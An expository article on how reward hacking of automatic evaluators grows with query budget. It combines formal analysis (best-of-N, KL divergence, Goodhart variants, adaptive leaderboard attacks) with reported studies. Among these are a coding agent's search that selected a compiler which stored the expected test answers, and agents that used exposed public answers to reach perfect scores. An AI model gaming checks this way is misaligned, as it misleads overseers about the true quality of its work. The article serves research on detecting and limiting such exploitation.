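# How exploitation of an automatic evaluator grows with search budget

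## What it means to spend queries on an automatic evaluator

Many AI systems produce their best work by searching against an automatic evaluator. The search proposes outputs, such as programs, answers or instructions for a language model. A scoring procedure gives each output a number, and the search keeps the one with the highest score. This spares people from having to judge every attempt. But no scoring procedure captures exactly what people want, and a search that makes enough attempts may find outputs that score well only because the scoring is flawed. Researchers call this reward hacking, specification gaming or overoptimisation, depending on the field.

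*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 30 programming tasks, includes a search for a C compiler that received each attempt's results on a set of visible tests. One candidate was a genuine compiler that passed 53% of them. The search selected a later candidate that stored the expected answers and passed 97%. On held-out tests, the genuine compiler passed 43% and the selected candidate passed none.

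The evaluator is the automatic procedure that scores outputs. Here it was the visible tests, but it can also be a verifier program, a public leaderboard, or a reward model (a neural network that learns to predict which outputs people would prefer). The proxy score is the number the evaluator returns, which the search tries to raise. The true score is the quality that the proxy score is meant to measure. An exploit is an output that scores highly because of a flaw in the evaluator rather than because it does the task. The query budget is the number of times the search may get a score from the evaluator.

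Experimenters cannot measure the true score directly, so they use a stronger or hidden evaluation instead. Zhao and colleagues used a held-out evaluation, one whose results never reach the search. Their hidden tests combine features that the visible tests check one at a time. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its judgments to serve as evaluators. Zhao and colleagues concede that a finite set of hidden tests cannot prove a program correct, and Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, asks researchers to say what their independent evaluation measures before they treat it as the truth.

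### What counts as one query

Although a budget has a simple definition, papers measure it in different units. Gao and colleagues count samples. In best-of-N, the simplest search, a language model writes N answers independently, the evaluator scores each once, and the highest-scoring answer is selected, so one sample is exactly one query. Zhao and colleagues count search steps. Each step is a coding agent's working session of up to 600 seconds (1,200 for compilers), during which the agent can use a terminal to run the visible tests repeatedly. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, count iterations of searches that make new programs by editing old ones, with 100 iterations per run.

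Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, count queries as feedback rounds. In each round, an agent takes up to 10 actions on a machine-learning project, the evaluator runs once, and a message from the user reports the score and asks for a better one. There are at most 30 rounds. The tasks come from contests on Kaggle, a site that runs public leaderboards, but a round gives the agent more access than a leaderboard submission would. A Kaggle contestant normally submits predictions and gets back a score, while the organisers keep the right answers. In this experiment, the answers to the public test set were in the agent's workspace, so the agent could read all of them before its first query.

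Training differs even more from best-of-N search, which carries nothing over from one question to the next. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator scores each output the model produces during training, called a rollout, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to favor outputs that scored well. A million rollouts may include only a handful for any one question, but what the model learns from that question can carry over to all the others.

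So these units have no fixed conversion rate. One unit may contain a single query or dozens. A query may return only a pass or fail, or a long error log with hints about what to change. An adaptive search also uses earlier scores to choose what to try next, and best-of-N does not, so a hundred attempts of each may find different things. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) avoided comparing numbers across papers whose protocols differed in what they measured, and called for studies to fix their attempt budgets in advance. One can safely compare a single method with itself at a small budget and a large one.

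### KL divergence

There is another way to express how much optimisation has taken place, which is to measure how far it has moved the outputs. A language model gives every possible output some probability, and optimisation changes those probabilities. KL divergence (the letters stand for Kullback and Leibler) puts a number on the change. Take an output from the optimised distribution, divide its new probability by its old one, and take the natural logarithm of the ratio. The average of this quantity over outputs from the optimised distribution is the divergence:

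KL = Σ new(y) × ln( new(y) / old(y) ), where the sum runs over all outputs y.

The divergence is measured in nats. It is 0 if nothing has changed, because every ratio is then 1. Suppose one particular exploit used to come up once in 20 attempts, and the optimised model now produces nothing else. The ratio is 20 and the divergence is about 3 nats. If the exploit had come up once in a million attempts, the same change would measure about 14 nats. A small divergence therefore does not rule out an exploit that was fairly common to begin with.

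In best-of-N, KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. Gao and colleagues put 1,000 samples at about 6 nats and 60,000 at about 10. In their reinforcement-learning runs it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and training took far more nats than best-of-N to reach its best true score and to start losing it again. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. A model that began every program with a new comment line, for example, would move a long way without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change could alter its behaviour a great deal. Wahi makes a similar point about prompts, where one added line may matter more than a page. KL divergence is properly used within one method, where it gives clean trends.

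### Finding an exploit, choosing it, building on it

An exploit does damage only if the search generates it and the evaluator ranks it first. In an adaptive search, later attempts may then build on it. These events have different causes, and a larger budget need not affect them equally.

The chance of finding an exploit depends on how readily the proposing model writes one and how many attempts it gets. Whether the exploit ranks first also depends on how well the honest candidates score. Stored answers that scored 97% beat an honest compiler that scored 53%, but they would have lost to one that scored 98%. Extra queries make both exploits and better honest candidates more likely. If an honest candidate gets full marks early, the search may never return an exploit it generates later, depending on how it breaks ties.

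Whether the search builds on an exploit depends on its rule for choosing what to work on next. Zhao and colleagues compared three such rules. AIDE, a tree search, extends the highest-scoring program so far, so an exploit that ranks first becomes the parent of further attempts. Linear always refines the latest program and returns the last one, so later programs can descend from an exploit that never ranked first. Autoresearch also works along a single chain of programs but keeps the highest-scoring one. Best-of-N does not build on exploits, because every attempt starts from scratch.

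Most of what a search generates contributes nothing to the final program. Pelleriti and colleagues traced the final program of each run back through its parents to the starting code. In runs of 100 iterations, the median chain had only 4 links on programming-contest problems and 6 on mathematical ones. An exploit may also end the search. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents built on OpenAI's GPT models often stopped soon after they reached a perfect public score. Of their runs that contained an exploit, 6.8% continued to the round limit, compared with 33.1% for Anthropic's Claude models, which tended to use the exposed answers less directly.

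### Measuring the damage

Researchers also differ in what they record at the end. Chen and colleagues report the share of runs in which a language model judge flagged an exploit in at least one round, which was 403 of 1,326. This share cannot fall as the rounds go by, because a run that contains an exploit at round 5 still contains it at round 30. Zhao and colleagues report the proxy-true gap, which is the proxy score minus the true score on a common scale. The gap was 97 points for the stored-answers compiler. Someone who only wants to use the result cares more about the true score of the final output than about either figure.

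A made-up example shows how much these can differ. It has a hundred runs at each of three budgets. In some runs, the final output is an exploit with a proxy score of 100 and a true score of 0. The other runs don't exploit the evaluator, and their programs improve with more search.

| Queries per run | Runs that end in an exploit | Honest runs: proxy / true | Mean proxy score | Mean true score | Mean gap |
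|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 50 / 30 | 55 | 27 | 28 |
| 100 | 20% | 90 / 85 | 92 | 68 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 100 / 95 | 100 | 57 | 43 |

Between 10 and 100 queries, the share of exploits doubles, the gap narrows, and the average output becomes more than twice as good. Between 100 and 1,000, the share doubles again, but the gap widens and the average output gets worse, even though the programs that don't exploit the evaluator keep improving. A researcher who recorded only the share of exploits would see it double both times and could not tell that the average output improved the first time and got worse the second.

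Published results also show that exploits, public scores and private performance can vary separately. In a pilot by Chen and colleagues, all ten runs exploited the exposed answers and reached 100% on the public examples, yet accuracy on private examples stayed near 81%, so most of the predictive ability remained. Zhao and colleagues describe a database program that had a 65-point gap (100% against 35%) without any deliberate cheating; it handled each type of query correctly by itself but failed when a query combined several. Wahi reports that changing a prompt to use an automatic judge's preferred vocabulary raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. On one contest problem, Pelleriti and colleagues found that one search framework gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests and another lost 1,610, although the second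 framework's public score had risen.

The gap between the proxy score and the true score can be large even when the evaluator ranks candidates correctly. If an evaluator adds ten points to every output's true score, the gap is ten, but the best candidate still scores highest every time. Wahi therefore recommends that researchers report the two scores separately, and suggests subtracting the gap that existed before any optimisation, so that bias the evaluator already had is not mistaken for an effect of search.

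### Luck and flaws

Some of the gap comes from selection error rather than exploits. Selection error is the amount by which the chosen output's proxy score overstates its quality because the search chose it for a high score. Suppose a search writes 1,000 equally fast programs and times each of them once, on a computer whose timings vary slightly. The program with the best time will seem faster than it is. A second timing would bring its figure back towards the average, whereas the stored-answers compiler would pass 97% of the visible tests however often anyone ran them.

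Luck is harder to distinguish from exploitation when it comes from which test cases the evaluator contains. In that case, only new test cases lower the score, but they also lower the score of a program that stores answers, so a drop on new tests doesn't show which of the two occurred. For pass/fail evaluators, a false pass is a wrong output that the evaluator accepts. The term covers both a program with a bug that no test triggers and a program written to fool the tests.

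Selection error also mostly leaves people with something less good than its score indicated, while a serious exploit can leave them with something worse than the search had already found, as happened when the stored answers displaced the honest compiler. This difference is only a tendency. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that even purely random error can lower the true score among the top scorers if very large errors are common enough.

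### Goodhart's law and hackable proxies

Goodhart's law is the usual name for the general pattern. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate several mechanisms behind it. The "regressional" effect is selection error, which they regard as unavoidable with any inexact measure. In the "extremal" effect, selection reaches unusual outputs where the relation between measure and goal no longer holds. The "causal" effect occurs when someone changes the measure without affecting the goal, like a teacher who alters grades. The "adversarial" effect occurs when another agent with its own goals manipulates the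 measure.

Most exploits fall under these last mechanisms, though Ulurmak and Kurban warn that a high score on poor work does not by itself show which mechanism produced it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the extremal effect as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because it involves a sharp change as optimisation grows. If that is right, finding no exploits at a small budget is weak evidence that there will be none at a large one.

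The law does not specify which measures are at risk, but Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give a formal criterion in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies (two ways of behaving) where switching from one to the other raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning the attic alone raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such pair of policies exists. Very few proxies are unhackable once policies may choose their actions with any probabilities, because the proxy must then rank all policies exactly as the true reward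 does, or one of the two rewards must rate all policies equally.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead calls a proxy hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some base policy, but the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

Neither definition includes a search budget. Skalse and colleagues ask whether any switch from one policy to another is harmful, and the definition in *Correlated Proxies* concerns the policies that score highest on the proxy, which a search with unlimited queries would eventually reach. Real searches stop well before that, after ten queries or ten thousand, and Skalse and colleagues caution that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteeing hacking. Whether a search finds an exploit before it stops depends on how rare exploits are among its attempts and how far they outscore the honest ones.

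## Theory of independent sampling

Best-of-N is the easiest search to analyse, because all its attempts come from the same distribution and none depends on another. Suppose that on some task each output has a probability p of being an exploit. It is something else with probability 1 − p, so N independent outputs contain no exploit with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one exploit is therefore

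1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each independent draw has a probability p of 0.001 of being an exploit, the chance that a search contains at least one is about 1% for 10 draws, 9.5% for 100, 63% for 1,000 and 99.3% for 5,000. While the number of draws N is small, this chance is close to N times p, so ten times the budget makes an exploit almost ten times as likely. The increase slows once most searches already contain an exploit.

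A small trial can also miss exploits that a larger search would find. If p is 0.03, the formula gives about a one in twenty chance that 100 draws will contain no exploit, but a search of 1,000 draws is practically certain to find one.

### Averages over many tasks

Researchers usually report an average over many tasks, and p varies from task to task. A convenient description of the variation is the Beta distribution, a family of distributions between 0 and 1 whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). Its mean is a/(a + b), and a small a puts many tasks close to p = 0. To find the share of tasks that still have no exploit after N draws, multiply the density by (1 − p)^N and integrate. The multiplication only raises the exponent of (1 − p), so the answer is a ratio of two standard integrals:

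share without an exploit = B(a, b + N) / B(a, b),

where B(a, b) is the integral of p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) from 0 to 1. For large N the ratio is close to a constant times N^(−a). Any one task's chance of having no exploit falls exponentially with N, but the share of such tasks falls only as a power of N.

The table gives the share of tasks with at least one exploit for three sets of tasks, all with an average p of 0.001.

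| Draws per task | Every task has p = 0.001 | p follows Beta(1, 999) | p follows Beta(0.5, 499.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 50% | 42% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 83% | 70% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 99.0% | 93% |

The three sets are hard to tell apart at 100 draws but differ widely by 5,000, because early draws find exploits on the tasks where they are common, and the remaining tasks are mostly those where exploits are rare. Putting the average p into the single-task formula would therefore overestimate the share of tasks on which an exploit is found at large budgets.

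The average curve also rises more gradually than the curve for a single task. On a single task, the chance of an exploit goes from 10% to 90% as the budget grows 22-fold, whatever the task's p. The same rise in the average takes an 81-fold increase if p follows Beta(1, 999) and about a 420-fold increase if p follows Beta(0.5, 499.5). The average combines many steep curves that rise at different budgets, so it can rise gradually even when the chance of an exploit changes suddenly on each task.

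*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in a reanalysis of language models' repeated attempts at 128 maths problems and of repeated attempts to jailbreak models (to get them to comply with harmful requests) with 159 prompts. For each problem or prompt, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while its average over all problems or prompts fell as a power law. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent a appears if and only if the density of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is proportional to p^(a−1) near zero. The rest of the distribution doesn't affect the exponent. For one model, Llama 3 8B, the average fell faster than a power law. This is consistent with the theorem, because every prompt worked on that model within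 the sampling budget, so it had no near-impossible cases. None of these data concern exploits, but the same mathematics applies to any event that independent draws can produce.

The number of draws needed depends heavily on the exponent. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, fitted Beta distributions to success rates on maths and coding problems and got exponents of about 0.35. If exploits behaved the same way, halving the share of tasks on which no exploit has been found would take about seven times as many draws. Levi also multiplies the curve by a ceiling below 100%. For exploits, the gap between the ceiling and 100% would represent tasks on which p is exactly zero.

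Variation between tasks could explain a slow average curve, but so could draws that partly repeat one another. Levi fitted the same data about as well with a model of repeated draws, in which N draws count as only 1 + 2^(−κ) + … + N^(−κ) independent ones. With κ = 0.5, 10,000 draws would count as about 200. Deciding between the two explanations requires the results of individual tasks, because both are consistent with the shape of the average curve.

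Forecasts have a related weakness because a thousand draws can't distinguish a p of one in ten thousand from a p of one in a million, since both will usually yield no successes. Schaeffer and colleagues handle this by fitting a distribution to all the tasks at once, including the number with no successes. On synthetic data, this gave about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the average curve. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses such fits to predict success at budgets larger than the one sampled. These predictions depend on the assumed shape of the distribution near zero, where the sample is least informative.

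### From finding an exploit to returning it

The discovery formula gives the chance that an exploit is among the candidates. Best-of-N returns it only if no honest candidate outscores it. Suppose each draw has a probability h of being an honest output that does. Then the search returns an exploit when it has drawn at least one and has drawn none of these better outputs, which happens with probability

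(1 − h)^N − (1 − h − p)^N.

If p = 0.01 and h = 0.001, exploits are ten times as common as honest outputs that beat them. The chance of returning an exploit is then 9% with 10 draws, 57% with 100, 37% with 1,000, and less than 1% with 5,000. This chance rises and then falls as the budget grows, although the chance of *finding* an exploit rises throughout.

If h is zero, this reduces to the discovery formula and the chance climbs towards 100%. The C compiler that stored its answers was close to this case, since it far outscored the honest one. With enough draws, best-of-N returns the highest-scoring output the model can write, so at very large budgets only the rank of exploits matters, however rare they are.

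### Selection error with normal noise

Now suppose the evaluator is noisy but has no exploitable flaw. Let each output's true quality V and the evaluator's error X be independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the proxy score be U = V + X. The variances add, so U has variance 2 and standard deviation √2. If m is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, the expected proxy score of the highest-scoring of N outputs is √2 × m.

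The proxy score is the sum of quality and error, which have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of any given score. The winner's expected true quality is therefore half its proxy score.

| Draws | Expected proxy score | Expected true score | Gap | True score if the evaluator had no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
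| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The proxy score and the true score both rise at every step, and the gap between them grows to two and a half times its initial size, even though no output in this model exploits the evaluator. A widening gap therefore doesn't by itself show exploitation, and a researcher who stopped the search because of it would miss further improvement in the true score.

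A noisier evaluator widens the gap between the winner's score and its true quality. In general, the share of the winning score that reflects true quality is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the quality and error variances. If quality had a variance of 1 and error a variance of 4, that share would be one fifth. Even then, the winner's true quality would keep rising with N, roughly as the square root of ln N. This model can't produce a decline in true quality as N grows.

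A rare bug in the same evaluator can make the expected true score of the winner fall as the number of draws grows. Suppose the bug adds 100 points to one output in a thousand, regardless of quality. With 10 draws, the winner's expected true score is 1.08, almost the same as without the bug. With 100 draws, it is 1.61. With 1,000, the search has usually hit the bug, and the expected true score falls to 0.97. With 10,000, there are about ten inflated outputs, and the winner is the one with the highest ordinary score among them, so the expected true score recovers slightly to 1.06. These figures assume that the inflated outputs are of average quality. If they did none of the work, the expected true score would fall much further.

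### How far best-of-N moves the outputs

The KL divergence of best-of-N has a simple formula. Rank all possible outputs by proxy score, and let u be the fraction of the original distribution that scores below a given output. For a random output, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The winner's u is below x only if all N draws are below x, which has probability x^N, so its density is N × u^(N−1). That density is also the ratio of new to old probability, and the divergence is the average of its logarithm. Since the average of ln u for the winner is −1/N, the result is

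KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Keeping the highest-scoring of n independent draws gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the original is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.4 nats for 10 draws, 3.6 for 100, 5.9 for 1,000 and 8.2 for 10,000. The formula is exact if scores are continuous, so that ties never occur.

Because language models produce discrete text, a search may draw the same text twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is then only an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as an equality. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-N can at most always choose the better one, which is a change of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

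The formula is usually close for long texts. If no single output has a probability above δ, the overstatement is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, which is 0.002 nats for 1,000 draws and a δ of one in a billion. The formula becomes inaccurate when N is large enough to draw the top-scoring output repeatedly. If that output is an exploit with probability 0.001, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, but the formula's value keeps rising with N, so the error is largest after the exploit is almost always selected. Tied scores also limit the divergence. If half of all outputs pass a test suite with full marks, selecting by that suite's scores can move the distribution by at most 0.69 nats.

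Best-of-N also makes any output at most N times as likely as it is in a single draw, a limit that training does not have. With 100 draws, an exploit with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each draw is selected in at most one in 10,000 searches on average.

### Errors with heavy tails

Under a normal distribution, an error above 6 standard deviations is about 32,000 times rarer than one above 4. If the chance of exceeding x fell as x^(−3) instead, the larger error would be only about three times rarer. A distribution is heavy-tailed when the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Power laws and lognormal distributions are examples.

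*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes how selecting for a high proxy score affects true quality when the error is heavy-tailed. It again takes the score to be quality plus independent error. It assumes that quality has a finite mean, that the error is subexponential (a slightly stricter condition than heavy-tailed), and that the tail of quality is lighter than the tail of error by a factor that grows faster than the score threshold. Under these assumptions, as the threshold rises, the average true quality of the outputs above it returns to the average of all outputs, so the benefit of selection disappears.

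In the rare-bug example above, the true score recovered slightly because every inflated output got the same 100 points, which left quality to decide among them. With a heavy-tailed error, a larger search keeps finding larger errors, so quality never comes to decide the winner. A very high sum of quality and error then almost always comes from one enormous error and unremarkable quality, whereas with normal noise both contribute substantially.

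The theorem concerns a random output that scores above a fixed threshold, but it also applies to best-of-N. Given the second-highest score, the winner is a random output that scored above it, and the second-highest score rises without limit as N grows. The theorem doesn't give the number of draws at which the decline begins. That number depends on how common large errors are, and a search may stop long before reaching it.

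Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in a safeguard used in reinforcement learning, where developers penalise the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. They proved that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high expected proxy score and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy makes extremely high-scoring outputs more likely, though still rare. Suppose outputs that score above a million have a probability of 10^(−18), as under the x^(−3) tail. Raising that probability to 10^(−5) adds at least 10 to the average score and produces a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. Under a tail that falls as e^(−x), the same gain by the same method would require a divergence of about 10 nats. If true quality is light-tailed, a divergence as small as 0.0003 nats leaves its average almost unchanged.

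This second result does not assume independence, but it shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Best-of-N would not find them at any realistic budget, because making an output 10^13 times as likely takes at least 10^13 draws.

The reassuring half of their theory does depend on independence. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is light enough, and quality has no upper limit, then the average true quality of outputs scoring above a threshold grows without bound as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues show that without independence, this can fail even if the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. In their counterexample, quality is standard normal. The evaluator is exactly right about outputs with quality below −1 or above 1, and makes normal errors with mean 0 and variance 4 on those in between. A score of 6 or more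 is then over a million times more likely to come from an in-between output with a large positive error than from an output whose quality is really that high. They give zero as the limit of average quality as the threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because the in-between outputs with quality near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score, but average quality still stops improving.

If the evaluator's error is independent of quality, even a heavy-tailed error can only lower the search result to the quality of a random draw. The search does worse than that only when high errors tend to occur with low quality, as when a program scores well because it skips the task.

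Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found that their scores appeared light-tailed. One gave approximately normal scores to random strings of tokens. The other gave approximately normal scores to text written by a chat model, but its scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also ran an optimiser that searched for high-scoring strings. If a model produced the best of these strings 1% of the time, its KL divergence from the original model would exceed 13 nats, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The search did not cover every possible string, and light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the error is light-tailed too.

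Yet true reward did fall in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, whose fitted scaling laws are the standard evidence for this decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that error and quality are dependent, though they allow that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails. If they are right, one has to know which outputs have large errors, as well as how large the errors get. This is even clearer when the score is the percentage of tests passed. Its errors can't be heavy-tailed because the score stops at 100, but resampling until an output passes still draws from all the outputs that pass, so the result depends on which ones do.

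### Evaluators with limited information

The normal-noise model assumes that each proxy score carries half a bit of information about the output's true quality, so scores for 10,000 outputs carry 5,000 bits and scores for a billion outputs carry half a billion. This assumption is generous because a real evaluator comes from a finite amount of human judgment, however many outputs it scores.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a proxy must contain to be safe for a perfect optimiser. A designer fixes the proxy, and the agent then learns everything about its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. When the proxy is fixed, nobody knows which outcomes the environment will make attainable. In their simplest example, outcomes fall into L groups, only one of which will be attainable, and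 the agent chooses the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. To be reliable, the proxy must therefore give a good outcome the highest reward in nearly every group. If knowledge about one group doesn't help with another, the proxy needs L times as much information as it would for a single group.

Their general theorem is

information in the proxy ≥ (1/α) × KL( Bern(v) ‖ Bern(q) ).

Here v is the average true reward the designer requires, and q is slightly more than the average from optimising an objective unrelated to the true one. Bern(x) is a coin that lands heads with probability x, and α is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a fully informed agent could bring about any particular outcome. With v = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the KL term is about 2.3 bits. If α is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two outputs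 conveys at most one bit, so a designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, or 2.3 billion if α is one in a billion. With less information, the average true reward must fall below v, which Marklund and colleagues call a catastrophe.

The theorem assumes that true rewards are independent across outcomes, so judging one outcome gives no information about any other. This is its weak point, because reward models are useful only when similar outputs tend to be similarly good. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a reward, with α now the chance of reaching a group. If an agent could reach some group 10% of the time, the bound in the example would shrink to about 23 bits. They argue that the requirement stays enormous because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable or unattainable together, so a whole group would be no easier to reach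 than one of its members. That is plausible for narrow groups but much less so for broad ones such as "the program compiles and gives correct results". The theorem doesn't determine which kind of group describes a real task.

The optimiser in this theorem finds the maximum, with no limit on queries. Marklund and colleagues' separate result for weaker optimisation, which they name Goldilocks' Law, covers an agent that trades expected proxy reward against KL divergence from policies chosen without any information. Optimising some proxy by some positive amount beats the best uninformed policy, however few bits the designer can supply, provided that the uninformed policies are not all equally good. So a little optimisation can help even when optimising to the limit does harm. The result doesn't locate the turning point, and it guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, not that the designer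 has it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, adapt this setup to get a bound that does include the amount of optimisation. Each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and the only information about these rewards is a set of M comparisons between pairs of responses. A given prompt makes a fraction f of all responses relevant. A policy within K nats of one that ignores the rewards can then improve the average true reward by at most

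σ × √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2fM) ) ).

The first term in the minimum limits even an error-free evaluator. Best-of-10,000 shifts the distribution by 8.2 nats, which allows a gain of at most 4.05σ, and the error-free search in the table above reached 3.85σ. The second term comes from the data. The comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2fM are relevant to the prompt. Any response outside those 2fM is on average no better than a random one.

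With 300,000 comparisons and an f of one in a thousand, the two terms are equal at 6.4 nats, which best-of-N reaches at about 1,600 draws. Beyond that, more draws cannot raise the ceiling on true reward. This does not itself imply that true reward declines, but if the proxy gives high scores to responses outside its data, the search will select outputs that are only average. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the crossover by 2.3 nats, so the ceiling would keep rising for about ten times as many draws.

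## Theory of searches that learn from each score

Selection error can grow much faster when a search uses its scores to decide what to try next, and not only to pick a winner. Each score carries some information about the quality of the output and some about the particular test cases in the evaluator. A search that accumulates enough information about the test cases can raise its proxy score without getting better at the task.

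Statisticians call the study of this problem adaptive data analysis. The field began with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). The usual example is a competition like those on Kaggle, where participants predict the hidden labels (the right answers) of n examples. The leaderboard score is the percentage of these labels that a submission gets right. The true score is the percentage that the participant's method would get right across the whole population the examples came from.

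Suppose a participant prepares all k submissions before seeing any score. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. It implies that the chance of any of the k scores being wrong by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n).

The number of submissions, k, only multiplies this chance, while ε and n are in the exponent. The largest error to expect therefore scales as √(log k / n), which grows very slowly with k. With 10,000 examples, the bound at 95% confidence is 1.4 percentage points for a single submission and 2.3 points for 1,000.

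This calculation assumes that the submissions don't depend on the hidden labels. Once a participant has seen a score, the next submission can depend on the labels through that score, and the bound no longer holds.

### A high score from random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how large the error can become, using a participant who knows nothing about the task. Each label is a yes or a no, and the participant proceeds as follows:

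1. Write k lists of random guesses. With 10,000 examples, each list gets about 50% right, give or take half a point.
2. Submit all the lists and read their scores.
3. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%. On average, these get about 50.4% right.
4. For each example, take the answer that most of the kept lists give, and submit these answers as the final list.

Each guess in a kept list is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. But the lists are independent, so a majority vote across several hundred of them is right noticeably more often than any one list. The final list's advantage over chance grows as √(k/n). Only the final list depends on earlier scores, so using feedback once is enough to make the advantage grow faster.

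In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, Zheng (2015) flips every answer in the lists that score below 50% instead of discarding them, so a list that is 49.6% right becomes 50.4% right. With 1,000 examples, this raised the leaderboard score from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions. In theory, the expected advantage over 50% after k submissions on n examples is about (1/π) × √(k/n), while k is well below n.

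The table applies Zheng's version to 10,000 examples. All figures are in percentage points, and the last two columns give the amount above 50%.

| Submissions | Bound on the largest error if all are fixed in advance | Best single list of random guesses | Majority vote of the same lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 29 |

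The majority vote gains 10 points with 1,000 submissions. If all submissions were fixed in advance, the bound on the error would not reach 10 points until there were about 10^85 of them.

Blum and Hardt ran their version of the attack on 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The participant didn't need to know which 4,000. The final list scored well above chance on the leaderboard but about 50% on the other 8,000 labels, because the scores contained no information about them. Rounding the scores offers little protection unless it is very coarse. The attack still works when the scores are off by up to 1/√n, where n is the number of leaderboard labels. With 4,000 labels that is 1.6 percentage points, far more than the error from Kaggle's rounding to the fifth decimal place.

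### Publishing less

An organiser can add random noise to the scores instead. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, gives the best error then known for general adaptive queries as roughly k^(1/4)/√n when k is at most n, an improvement on √(k/n). But under a standard assumption about which computations are hard, Hardt and Ullman, and separately Steinke and Ullman, showed that no computationally efficient method can keep its answers accurate for more than about n² adaptive queries. With 10,000 examples, that is about 100 million queries.

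Blum and Hardt avoid this limit by aiming to give an accurate score only for a participant's best submission so far. Under their mechanism, the Ladder, if a new submission beats the previous best by a set margin, the leaderboard publishes its score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, and the participant learns only that the new submission wasn't a clear improvement.

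With a margin of one point, the published score can rise at most about 100 times, however many submissions there are. A short code can therefore record everything the participant has learned: which submissions produced a rise, and what the new score was. Few codes means few possible histories, and so few submissions that the participant could ever have been led to make. The bound for fixed queries then applies to all of those at once. A smaller margin would publish more precise scores but allow more histories. The best compromise gives an error of order

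(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

The error bound now depends on the logarithm of the number of submissions, as it did for fixed queries, but it shrinks more slowly as n grows. With 10,000 examples, Zheng's slightly tighter version of the bound is about 12 points for 1,000 submissions and 15 points for a million. The guarantee is therefore loose at this size, but it hardly weakens as submissions increase. On an unprotected leaderboard, the majority vote would get almost every label right after 100,000 submissions. In simulation, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. Under a version of the majority vote adapted to it, its error was no larger than expected from the highest-scoring of k random lists.

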